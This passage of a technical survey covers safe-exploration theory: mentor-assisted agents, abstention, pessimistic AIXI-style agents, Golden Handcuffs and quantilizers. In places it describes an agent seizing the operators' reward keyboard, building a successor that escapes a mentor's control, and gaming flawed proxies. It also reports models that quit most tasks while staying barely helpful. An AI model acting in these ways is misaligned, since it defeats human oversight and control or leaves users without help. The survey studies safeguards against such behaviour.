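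A mentor removes the impossibility in the same way as a recording of the choice, because the agent can do what the mentor would do. Unlike a recording, a mentor can also answer questions about whatever state the agent is in. An agent that asked at every step would have zero regret, but it would save the mentor no work. Researchers therefore look for agents whose total regret and total number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the average of each per step falls towards zero.

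### Why a few questions may not be enough

In most real problems the same state never occurs twice, so the agent has to apply an answer about one state to another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume what they call *local generalization*:

|μ(s, π₀(s)) − μ(s, π₀(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Here μ(s, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, π₀ is the mentor's policy, and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between two states. With L = 1, following advice that the mentor gave in a state 0.01 away adds at most 0.01 to the risk of catastrophe. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the designer describes the state. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, spots of 3 and 3.1 mm have to count as far apart.

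Local generalization alone is not enough. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random at each of a million steps, and the agent may ask 1,000 questions. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong on about 450,000 steps. The average risk of a wrong guess is only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of getting through all million steps is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to get through. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove more generally that if the number of questions an agent asks grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, there are environments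 in which it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would avoid.

The solution is to assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *Littlestone dimension*, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. If it is finite and the state has n dimensions, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions it asks grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For n = 1, these are T^(−1/3) and T^(5/6).

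This result covers only safety, and an agent can avoid catastrophe without earning any reward. It also uses a current-state comparison, so it does not count the harm of reaching worse states. The 2024 paper ended with the question of whether an agent could earn high reward with few requests for help when its actions have permanent effects and it gets only one attempt.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

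Plaut and colleagues answered that question in 2025, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. At each step their agent observes the state, decides whether to ask the mentor, sees the mentor's action if it asked, and then acts. It never observes a reward. They measure regret against a mentor who starts in the same state as the agent, so an agent in Hell keeps losing reward relative to a mentor in Heaven.

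The proof builds the agent from simpler ones in three reductions. As an example, suppose there are T = 10,000 steps, a one-dimensional state between 0 and 1, two actions, L = 1, and a policy class with Littlestone dimension d = 5.

The first reduction lowers the number of questions the agent asks the mentor. A learner that sees the mentor's action after every guess makes at most 5 mistakes. The new agent asks at an average of k = 1,000 randomly chosen steps and updates the learner only then. Because those steps are a fair sample of the whole run, the expected number of mistakes rises by a factor of at most T/k = 10, to at most 50.

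The second reduction makes each mistake small. Before following the learner's suggestion, the agent looks for a stored answer in which the mentor took the suggested action in a state within ε = 0.01 of the current one. If it finds none, it asks the mentor and follows the answer. Every remaining mistake is therefore an action that the mentor chose in a nearby state. By local generalization, each adds at most Lε = 0.01 to the risk, so the 50 mistakes add at most 0.5. The distance check requires a few hundred more questions, because about a hundred stored answers per action cover the whole range.

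The third reduction uses the same algorithm to turn the safety guarantee into a reward guarantee. Plaut and colleagues apply local generalization to the environment's response, so each mistake changes the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.01. The chance that a mistake ever takes the agent off the mentor's path is therefore at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. In the worst case, which the proof uses, leaving the path loses the full reward at every later step, so this adds at most 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 to the regret. Each mistake can also lose up to 1 at the step where it happens, which adds at most 50, so the total regret is at most 5,050.

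That is half of the available reward, but the bound improves with time. At T = 100 million, the agent asks a million random questions and uses ε = 0.0001. It makes at most 500 mistakes on average, and the bound on its regret falls to about 5% of the available reward.

For a state with n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). They prove that regret and questions are then both at most of order

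T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

up to a logarithm and factors that depend on L, the policy class and the spread of the states. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. A weaker condition on the class, finite VC dimension, is enough if the environment draws states at random without concentrating them too heavily in any region.

The theorem holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, even if nobody knows the function. But as with cloning, this means the agent can only match the mentor and has no way to look for something better.

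The number of dimensions makes an enormous difference. With all other factors set to 1, the exponent gives these figures:

| Dimensions | Exponent | Average regret, and share of steps with a question, after a million steps | Steps until both averages reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 70 | 141/142 | 0.91 | 10¹⁴² |

Halving the averages takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about 4 million times as many in ten dimensions. GLUCOSE, the insulin-dosing system, uses more than 70 measurements, so on these figures a doctor would still have to answer questions about nine doses in ten after a million doses. This happens because the distance check needs stored answers close to every state the agent may meet, and the number of answers required grows exponentially with the dimension. Irreversible mistakes do not worsen the exponent. Plaut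 and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces where the agent can recover from every error.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Searching the policy class takes a lot of computation, and the agent must observe the full state and compute distances between states perfectly. The agent currently starts without any recorded demonstrations, and they expect that providing some could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

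### An agent that can surpass its mentor

Six years earlier, Kosoy had proved a guarantee that does allow the agent to beat its mentor, but for a much smaller class of problems. These problems have finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward of each state. The agent also starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of them true, each describing both how the environment responds and how the mentor behaves. At any step the agent can *delegate*, meaning the mentor acts and the agent watches.

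The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- it never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still attainable;
- it takes an optimal action with probability greater than some ε.

A mentor can meet both conditions and still be mediocre. Suppose ten treatments are all safe, and one has a reward of 0.9 while the others have 0.5. A mentor who picks at random chooses the best one a tenth of the time, which satisfies the second condition for any ε below 0.1, and earns 0.54 on average. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would also average 0.54, but Kosoy's agent approaches 0.9.

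The agent keeps a probability for each hypothesis. At regular intervals it draws one at random according to these probabilities and adopts the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor never does anything ruinous. If the hypotheses disagree, the agent delegates to the mentor, whose choice is evidence about which hypothesis is true. In Heaven or Hell, the mentor chooses the first action under one hypothesis and the second under the other, so the agent learns which is true by delegating once.

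The agent starts with a limited amount of uncertainty and each delegation removes some of it, so the agent delegates a limited number of times. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, as a fraction of the largest possible discounted reward. This regret is at most of order (1−γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). The agent plans roughly 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. Halving the regret bound requires a planning horizon 16 times as long, over which the agent delegates about twice as many times in total.

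The bound also grows as N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, it falls to 0.1 only at a horizon of about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1 and recoverable mistakes do as little harm as possible. Updating the probabilities becomes intractable with many hypotheses, which is one reason Plaut and colleagues replaced the probabilities with distances.

### What the mentor has to provide

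All of these results require a mentor who answers immediately whenever the agent asks. The two papers by Plaut and co-workers also require the mentor to have one fixed action for each state. Two doctors who work alternate shifts and prescribe different doses would violate this condition unless the state records who is on duty. In Kosoy's result, the mentor's action in a given state may vary at random.

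Only Kosoy requires the mentor to be safe. The other two theorems hold for any mentor, but they guarantee performance only up to the mentor's level, so an agent with a reckless mentor may cause as much harm as the mentor would. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor is available, it may be better to give up the application.

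The mentor may also have to advise in situations it would never have got into. A careful driver, for example, may have no idea how to recover from a skid. Kosoy's two conditions apply in every state, so they require the mentor to be competent in these situations too. The 2024 theorem doesn't require this, but it measures regret against a mentor placed in the same bad situation, so the agent's regret looks small if the mentor is helpless there. The 2025 proof treats the agent as having lost everything once it leaves the mentor's path, so the quality of the mentor's advice beyond that point doesn't affect the bound, although the advice must still satisfy local generalization.

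These three papers offer proofs rather than experiments. The proofs assume that the agent can recognise an unfamiliar state, and the closest experiments study that assumption. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used the video game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent could ask a second agent, trained on such levels, what to do.

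Help improved the results even when the agent asked rarely. But an agent that asked when it was unsure of its next action usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. An agent that asked when it detected unusual observations did better, but only about as well as one that asked at random moments. Policies that learned when to ask on the test levels did far better, so the problem was when the other agents asked, not the help they received. Trinh and colleagues found signs that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin. If so, a distance computed from that representation would make a level with a misplaced coin look familiar, and Plaut and colleagues' agent would not ask.

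*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing of requests more widely, comparing 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. It evaluated over 2,600 policies for deciding at each step whether the agent or an expert should act. The agent did not interact with the expert during training, and each step under the expert's control carried a penalty. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. The experts were programs that were always available, so neither study tests how a human mentor would cope with the requests.

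### Abstaining when nobody can help

Sometimes there is no mentor, or there are too few for all the systems in use. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can abstain but cannot ask for help. In each round it sees an input and either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or uses a policy it learned earlier. The policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It works at one central, familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

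An agent that always uses its policy in the first round, as standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. If every input is very unfamiliar, even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out whether the policy works, and no algorithm can guarantee that average regret falls to zero.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever the input is farther than about ln T from the centre, which is 14 for a million rounds. It divides the region inside this limit into small cubes and uses the policy in each cube until the results show, with high confidence, that it does harm there. From then on it abstains in that cube. A single trial costs at most about 14L, so the agent risks bad outcomes but not unlimited ones. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, total regret is at most of order

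T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · Pr(input outside the region)

The bound compares the agent with the better of abstaining and using the old policy in each round. In the long run, the agent therefore does at least as well on average as it would by always abstaining or always using the old policy. But the logarithm weakens the bound so much that it takes about 25 million rounds to improve on the bound for permanent abstention, even when n = 1, the constants are set to 1, and no inputs fall outside the region.

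In small simulations with one-dimensional inputs, the algorithm did well in all four settings. A standard algorithm did equally well in some of them but lost heavily when extreme inputs were common and the policy failed on them. The designer has to know L and the amount of noise. The model also assumes that the agent's choices never affect later inputs, so no choice can trap the agent in a bad state. Doing nothing must also be safe, which may hold for a program that reads X-rays and can decline a case, but not for a car on a motorway.

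Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested a simple form of abstention in 12 language models. The models used tools such as bank accounts and door locks in 144 simulated tasks in which the user's instructions left out something important. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

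Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score more than doubled, from 1.01 to 2.22, as it quit 72% of the tasks. Its helpfulness hardly changed, but was already only about 1 out of 3. Another language model assigned the scores, and stopping was the right choice unusually often in these tasks, so quitting could reduce helpfulness more in ordinary work. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the stricter instruction, and its safety score fell slightly, from 0.45 to 0.41.

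## Pessimistic agents in environments of any kind

The theorems about mentors require a designer to supply structure, such as a distance between states or a finite list of hypotheses. Another line of work assumes little more than that a computer program could simulate the environment. In such an environment, what happens next may depend on the entire history, the same situation may never recur, and any mistake may be permanent.

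The standard model of an agent for such environments is *AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment whose program is n bits long gets a weight of roughly 2^(−n), so a 10-bit environment starts with about one in a thousand. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. Some of the programs stop producing output after a while, which *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analyses as a chance that the agent dies. No computer can run AIXI, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains. Theorists use such agents to find out which guarantees would be possible with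 unlimited computing power.

### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

AIXI may never become optimal, because it can stop exploring too soon. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example that amounts to a choice between two levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability one half to the second lever never giving a reward, and one quarter to it giving 1 from the start. With γ = 0.9, and values scaled to an average per step, one early pull of the second lever is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.59, more than the first lever's 0.5. But if the second lever still gives 0 at step 100, the probability that it always will is 102/103. Another pull is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying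 it and never finds out if it starts to give rewards at step 200.

The usual remedy is more exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent, like Kosoy's, draws a hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true. Some agents that explore this way are *asymptotically optimal*, which means that in every computable environment their expected future reward approaches the most that any agent could get from the same position, at least on average over time.

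Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotic optimality is a dangerous guarantee. Suppose the agent presses a red button ten times and then never again. Some computable environment matches the true one exactly until the eleventh press, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never sees a difference between the two, so it behaves the same way in both and misses out on that reward forever in the second. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore cannot stop at ten presses, or at any other number. The same argument applies to every computable way of acting in any situation that keeps coming up. It assumes only that the true environment does not already give close to the maximum reward forever.

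If one of these ways of acting destroys the agent 1% of the time, the agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts and no chance of surviving infinitely many. It can escape only if it reaches a point where nothing it does could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues count this as incapacitation, because an agent in the real world with no way to destroy itself has lost most of its abilities. A destroyed agent still meets the definition of optimality, which compares it only with what other agents could do from the same state, and none could do better.

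### Leaving exploration to the mentor

Cohen and colleagues therefore aim only for an agent that does at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, *Mentee*, chooses actions as AIXI does but never explores by itself. It calculates how much its beliefs would change, measured by KL divergence, if the mentor acted for the next few steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control.

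Like Kosoy's agent, Mentee has only a limited amount to learn. If it starts with 20 bits of uncertainty, for example, it can expect at most 40 periods in which it learns half a bit. The probability that it defers to the mentor therefore falls to zero. By then Mentee can accurately predict the reward from the mentor's policy and would switch to that policy if its own earned less, so in the limit its expected future reward is at least the mentor's.

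Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps, which gave a reward of −30 at every step after the agent entered one. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The test was small, and the mentor was a program with perfect knowledge of the traps.

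Mentee explores safely, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that when it acts for itself, it may still misjudge an action that nobody has tried and destroy itself.

### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that weakness. Its agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. With β = 0.95 and four models at 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, it keeps the first three. It then finds the policy with the best worst case across the models it kept.

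Petrik and colleagues take the worst case of the *gain* over the baseline, so copying the baseline is always acceptable. Cohen and Hutter take the worst case of the reward itself, which could make the agent too cautious to match its mentor. To prevent this, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs at every step, and computes what the mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if that amount exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero. As with Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring falls to zero.

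The new result concerns *unprecedented events*. Let E be any event that a computer could check for within set limits on time and memory. Then

Pr[the agent is never the first to cause E] ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w_E

Here w_E is the prior weight of a model that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, no observation can favour the true model over this one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this model among those it considers, so any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers. The designers need only a limit on how complex E could be, and do not have to define it or even think of it in advance.

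This guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If w_E is one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, β has to be 0.99999999. A realistic model of the world would start with a much smaller weight, although a long initial period under the mentor's control would shift belief towards accurate models.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that pessimism also helps when the agent is unsure what its reward measures. The data may fit both the hypothesis that the reward reflects how satisfied the operators are and the hypothesis that it is whatever number someone types on a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that takes both hypotheses seriously would expect little reward from doing so, because seizing the keyboard would leave the operators dissatisfied, and the first hypothesis then predicts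 a low reward.

In a summary posted under the same title on the AI Alignment Forum, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) doubts how useful the agent would be. If it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety, it might never become much better than a human, and practical approximations might lose the safety results. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questions whether any method that does not consider human values can be safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and still useful enough to replace other techniques.

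The agent can beat its mentor, at least in a toy case. The mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads pays 1 while tails pays 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An observer who watches for long enough will become 99% certain that the choices are biased, and reaching that certainty is an unprecedented event. A very pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause such an event, so the mentor must usually make the choice that brings the observer to 99%.

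### Golden Handcuffs and the imagined penalty

*Golden Handcuffs*, a design from April 2026, replaces the worst case with an imagined penalty. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects familiar behaviour to keep earning them, but anything new might bring −L forever.

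The agent has one or more mentors. At step t, unless a mentor is already in the middle of a run, it proceeds as follows:

1. With probability t^(−1/3), it picks a mentor at random and gives it control for ln t/(6(1−γ)) steps.
2. Otherwise it computes the highest expected value that any policy could achieve from here, scaled to lie between −L and 1. If the result is −1 or lower, a mentor acts.
3. If the result is above −1, the *optimiser* acts, which means that the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

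Suppose the agent gives probability p to the hypothesis that it will receive −L forever whatever it does, and expects at most 1 otherwise. The expected value is then at most

(1 − p) − pL = 1 − (L + 1)p

This falls to −1 when p reaches 2/(L+1). With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of the penalty is enough to bring in a mentor.

These safety handovers become rare, because the penalty never arrives. Each time it fails to appear, Bayes' rule reduces the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it. Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of steps on which the value is −1 or lower is at most

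L/(1−γ) · ln(1/w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment.

The random runs in step 1 also become rarer, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, the formulas give these figures:

| Step t | Chance of starting a random run | Length of a run | Share of steps in random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| One billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| One trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

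### What Golden Handcuffs guarantees

The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. For any fixed ε, count the steps among the first T on which the agent's expected future reward is at least ε below the best mentor's. This number grows more slowly than

T^(2/3 + ε)

so for small ε, the share of such steps tends to zero. The agent can also overtake all its mentors, because the theorem does not limit how well it does.

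In the proof, the agent learns what each mentor earns from the random runs. A Bayesian agent's predictions about the behaviour it actually follows have a limited total error, and that behaviour includes following every mentor, so its predictions about the mentors become accurate. Since the optimiser chooses the policy with the highest predicted value, it can fall behind a mentor only when predictions are wrong or when a handover interrupts its plan. Up to a logarithmic factor, the random runs take about T^(2/3) steps. Rarer runs would take less time, but the part of the bound that comes from prediction errors grows as the inverse square of their frequency. With a frequency of t^(−1/3), that part is also of order T^(2/3).

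The safety theorem, like Cohen and Hutter's, concerns events without precedent. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell from the agent's record whether E has just happened. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the optimiser never triggers E before a mentor does. The constant C is the same for every event and every L. Unlike the pessimistic agent's guarantee, this one has no probability of failure.

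The argument for it starts with all the programs that have predicted the agent's experience so far. Each can be altered to check for E and give a reward of −L forever once it happens. This adds about K(E) + C bits, so the altered programs have at least a 2^(−(K(E)+C)) share of the original programs' weight. That share does not shrink before E happens, because both versions make the same predictions until then. Immediately after an action that triggered E, the agent would have to assign at least this probability to a permanent penalty. If L is as large as the theorem requires, the expected value would then be −1 or lower. The optimiser acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses an action that triggers E. If every available action would trigger E, a mentor takes over.

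If L is above the minimum, a mentor's mistake does not remove the protection at once. With L at 1,000 times the minimum, the optimiser cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences of E. The agent also calls in a mentor when the surprise comes from outside, such as an alarm that has never sounded before. The mentor can then take precautions or shut the agent down.

### The price of a larger penalty

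Each additional bit in K(E) doubles the L required, and a larger L weakens the capability theorem. The theorem comes from a bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls, and the largest terms in that bound grow as L² · T^(2/3). To keep the bound on the average squared shortfall the same, T has to grow as L⁶, so each extra bit multiplies the time required by 64.

The table below assumes one mentor, γ = 0.99, C = 0 and a prior weight of 2^(−20) for the true environment. These assumptions are generous, since 20 bits can describe only a simple environment. The last column gives the number of steps after which the theorem guarantees a root-mean-square shortfall below 0.1, where the highest possible value is 1.

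| K(E) in bits | Penalty L | Limit on expected safety handovers | Steps until the shortfall is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.4 million | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| 20 | 1 million | 1.5 billion | 3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.8 × 10³³ | 10¹⁹² |

A hundred bits hold about 12 characters of text. A program that recognises a catastrophe from camera images would be far longer. For a program of 1,000 characters, L would have more than 2,400 digits. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might catch up with its mentor much sooner. No experiment has yet tested how much capability a real agent would lose for a given amount of safety.

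The capability theorem uses a current-state comparison, so it counts a jump from Open into Trap as a shortfall on a single step, however much reward the agent loses afterward. Only the safety theorem can therefore protect against Trap. "The agent has just jumped" is a simple event, so a moderate L rules it out as long as no mentor jumps. But if a series of ordinary-looking steps leads into a trap, it may take a long program to recognise that series. If L is too small for that program, neither theorem protects the agent.

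As in the earlier mentor results, the mentors may have to take over in situations they would never have got into themselves. If a mentor then causes a catastrophe, the theorem still holds, because it limits only catastrophes that the optimiser triggers.

### Good surprises are blocked too

The safety theorem applies to every sufficiently simple event, whether good or bad. Suppose the clinicians on a ward have never kept every patient's glucose in range for a whole month. A short program can check whether this has happened, so a large L prevents the optimiser from being the first to achieve it. The agent can still combine actions its mentors have taken, or take the best of them more often, as in the coin example. But it can't pass a simple milestone until a mentor happens to pass it first.

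More capable or adventurous mentors would loosen this restriction, if someone could show they were safe. The restriction tightens if the mentors are short programs. "No mentor would ever do this" is then a simple event, so with a large enough L the optimiser never takes an action that all its mentors would rule out. Cohen and Hutter prove a similar result for their pessimistic agent. A human mentor has no such short description, so L would have to be enormous.

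Golden Handcuffs is also impossible to run as defined. Its hypotheses include every computable environment, and no program can always decide whether the expected value has fallen to −1. Cohen and Hutter's version restricts the hypotheses to programs with limited time and memory, so it can be approximated, but the approximation is still far too slow for anything except very simple sets of models. Neural networks might replace the ideal Bayesian calculation, but the proofs would not automatically apply to them.

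Even an exact implementation could fail if the agent built a successor without the safeguard. A mentor who took control of the original agent might then be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem rules this out only if no mentor has built such a system before and L is large enough for a program that can recognise one. That program may have to be long, because the agent might write the successor's code in many small, ordinary-looking steps.

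## Limiting how far an agent may depart from the demonstrator

Golden Handcuffs protects against catastrophes that nobody has described, but it needs unlimited computing power and an enormous imagined penalty. A limit on the likelihood ratio also covers undescribed harms, and its proof takes one line. Suppose no trajectory τ is more than 1/q times as likely under the new policy as under the baseline:

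π(τ) ≤ π₀(τ)/q

Let c(τ) be any cost that is never negative. Then

E_π[c] = Σ π(τ) · c(τ) ≤ Σ π₀(τ) · c(τ)/q = E_π₀[c]/q

The policy's expected cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's, whatever the cost is. If the clinicians' dosing puts one patient in 10,000 into a coma, a policy with q = 0.1 puts at most one in 1,000 into a coma. If their dosing never causes a coma, neither does the new policy's. The designer does not need a model of the environment, because the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio.

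A looser limit would not guarantee the bound. It would let some trajectory be more than 1/q times as likely under the agent as under the baseline, and the bound would fail if the entire cost fell on that trajectory.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed *quantilizers* around this bound, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the results. A q-quantilizer ranks the baseline's possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities under the baseline. If a doctor might choose any of 100 equally likely treatment plans, a 0.1-quantilizer uses each of the ten highest-scoring plans with probability 10% instead of 1%, so its expected cost is at most 10 times the baseline's. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is 100 times. With q = 1 the agent copies the baseline, and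 as q approaches zero it always takes the highest-scoring action the baseline might take.

The quantilizer has the highest proxy reward of all policies that satisfy the cap, because it raises the probabilities of the best-scoring actions as far as the cap allows before it gives any probability to the others. A simple approximation is to draw ten actions from the baseline and take the one with the highest score. An action with probability p appears among ten draws with probability at most 10p, so the cap of 10 still holds.

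"At most ten times as bad" is a much weaker promise than "no worse". To connect them, Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, splits the true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the proxy omits. Suppose the hidden part is never positive, and costs the baseline k on average. It then costs the quantilizer at most k/q, so

true gain over the baseline ≥ proxy gain − k · (1/q − 1)

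The quantilizer is guaranteed to be no worse than the baseline only if the proxy gain is at least as large as the added harm. If the proxy scores of a set of treatment plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the baseline averages 0.5 and a 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95, a proxy gain of 0.45.

| q | Proxy gain | Guaranteed change in true reward, k = 0.02 | Guaranteed change in true reward, k = 0.1 |
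|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.27 | −0.45 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 | −0.49 | −4.41 |

At q = 0.1, the proxy gain of 0.45 exceeds the added harm, which is at most 0.18 when k is 0.02. When k is 0.1, the added harm could be as high as 0.9, and the quantilizer might be much worse than the doctor. This worst case occurs if all of the doctor's hidden harm comes from the best-scoring tenth of the plans. That is plausible because a plan can score well by skipping something that the proxy ignores. If hidden harm were unrelated to the score, the quantilizer would cause only as much of it as the doctor does, which is k.

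Carey's post *When to use quantilization* argues that the agent should copy the baseline if the proxy scores hardly vary, because it has little to gain and something to lose. Quantilizing helps when some fairly common actions are much better than average. But the designer needs an upper limit on k, a loss that the proxy by definition leaves out. Prinster and colleagues' method can choose a cap from data, but only for a measurable loss.

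### Hidden benefits and the experiments

The assumption that the hidden part is never positive matters because the guarantee limits hidden costs but does not preserve hidden benefits. Suppose half of a doctor's plans have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden cost of 10, so the two cancel on average. If the harmful half has slightly better proxy scores, a 0.5-quantilizer uses only harmful plans and loses 10 on average. Its average hidden cost is twice the baseline's, which the guarantee allows, but it no longer gets the benefits that offset that cost. MIRI lists this as a known weakness, since ordinary actions may often have very good or very bad consequences.

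Carey proves that if hidden rewards can be arbitrarily large, whether positive or negative, any departure from the baseline can lose an unlimited amount, which restates the earlier result about unrestricted rewards. If hidden losses are bounded but hidden gains are not, quantilizing is again the wrong choice, and the best guarantee comes from either copying the baseline or maximising the proxy.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. The proxies rewarded a car that had to climb out of a valley for being far to the right, a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a pinball player for points, including those from trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained only on the proxy exploited it in every task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which Carey built by cloning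 only the best-scoring human demonstrations, earned more true reward than these agents in all three tasks.

The quantilizers compared less favourably with an agent that cloned all the demonstrations. On the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than this agent, but those with larger q did not. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Only pinball met the condition that the hidden part is never positive, and even there the theorem did not strictly apply, because a network trained on the top demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer. These results support quantilizing as an alternative to optimising a bad proxy, but give little support for it as a way to do no worse than the demonstrator.

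### How small departures compound

Applying the cap to each action instead of the whole trajectory allows much larger departures, because the ratios multiply across steps. A cap of 1.1 per step permits a ratio of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, over 100 steps. A disaster with a probability of one in a million under the baseline could then have a probability as high as 1.4%. Keeping the whole trajectory within a ratio of 10 would require a cap of about 1.023 on each of the 100 steps.

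In a two-round game, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 each round and earns that amount, while the baseline picks uniformly at random. An agent that picks at random from the top eighth of numbers in each round earns 1.875 on average, but some pairs of numbers become 64 times as likely as under the baseline. An agent that picks at random from the top eighth of pairs, ranked by their total, earns about 1.67 on average, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely.

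In an extreme case, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the baseline does each with probability one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trader always chooses the trades that write a particular dangerous program, the probability it gives each trade is never more than twice the baseline's. But it is certain to produce a sequence that the baseline would produce with probability 2^(−1,000,000).

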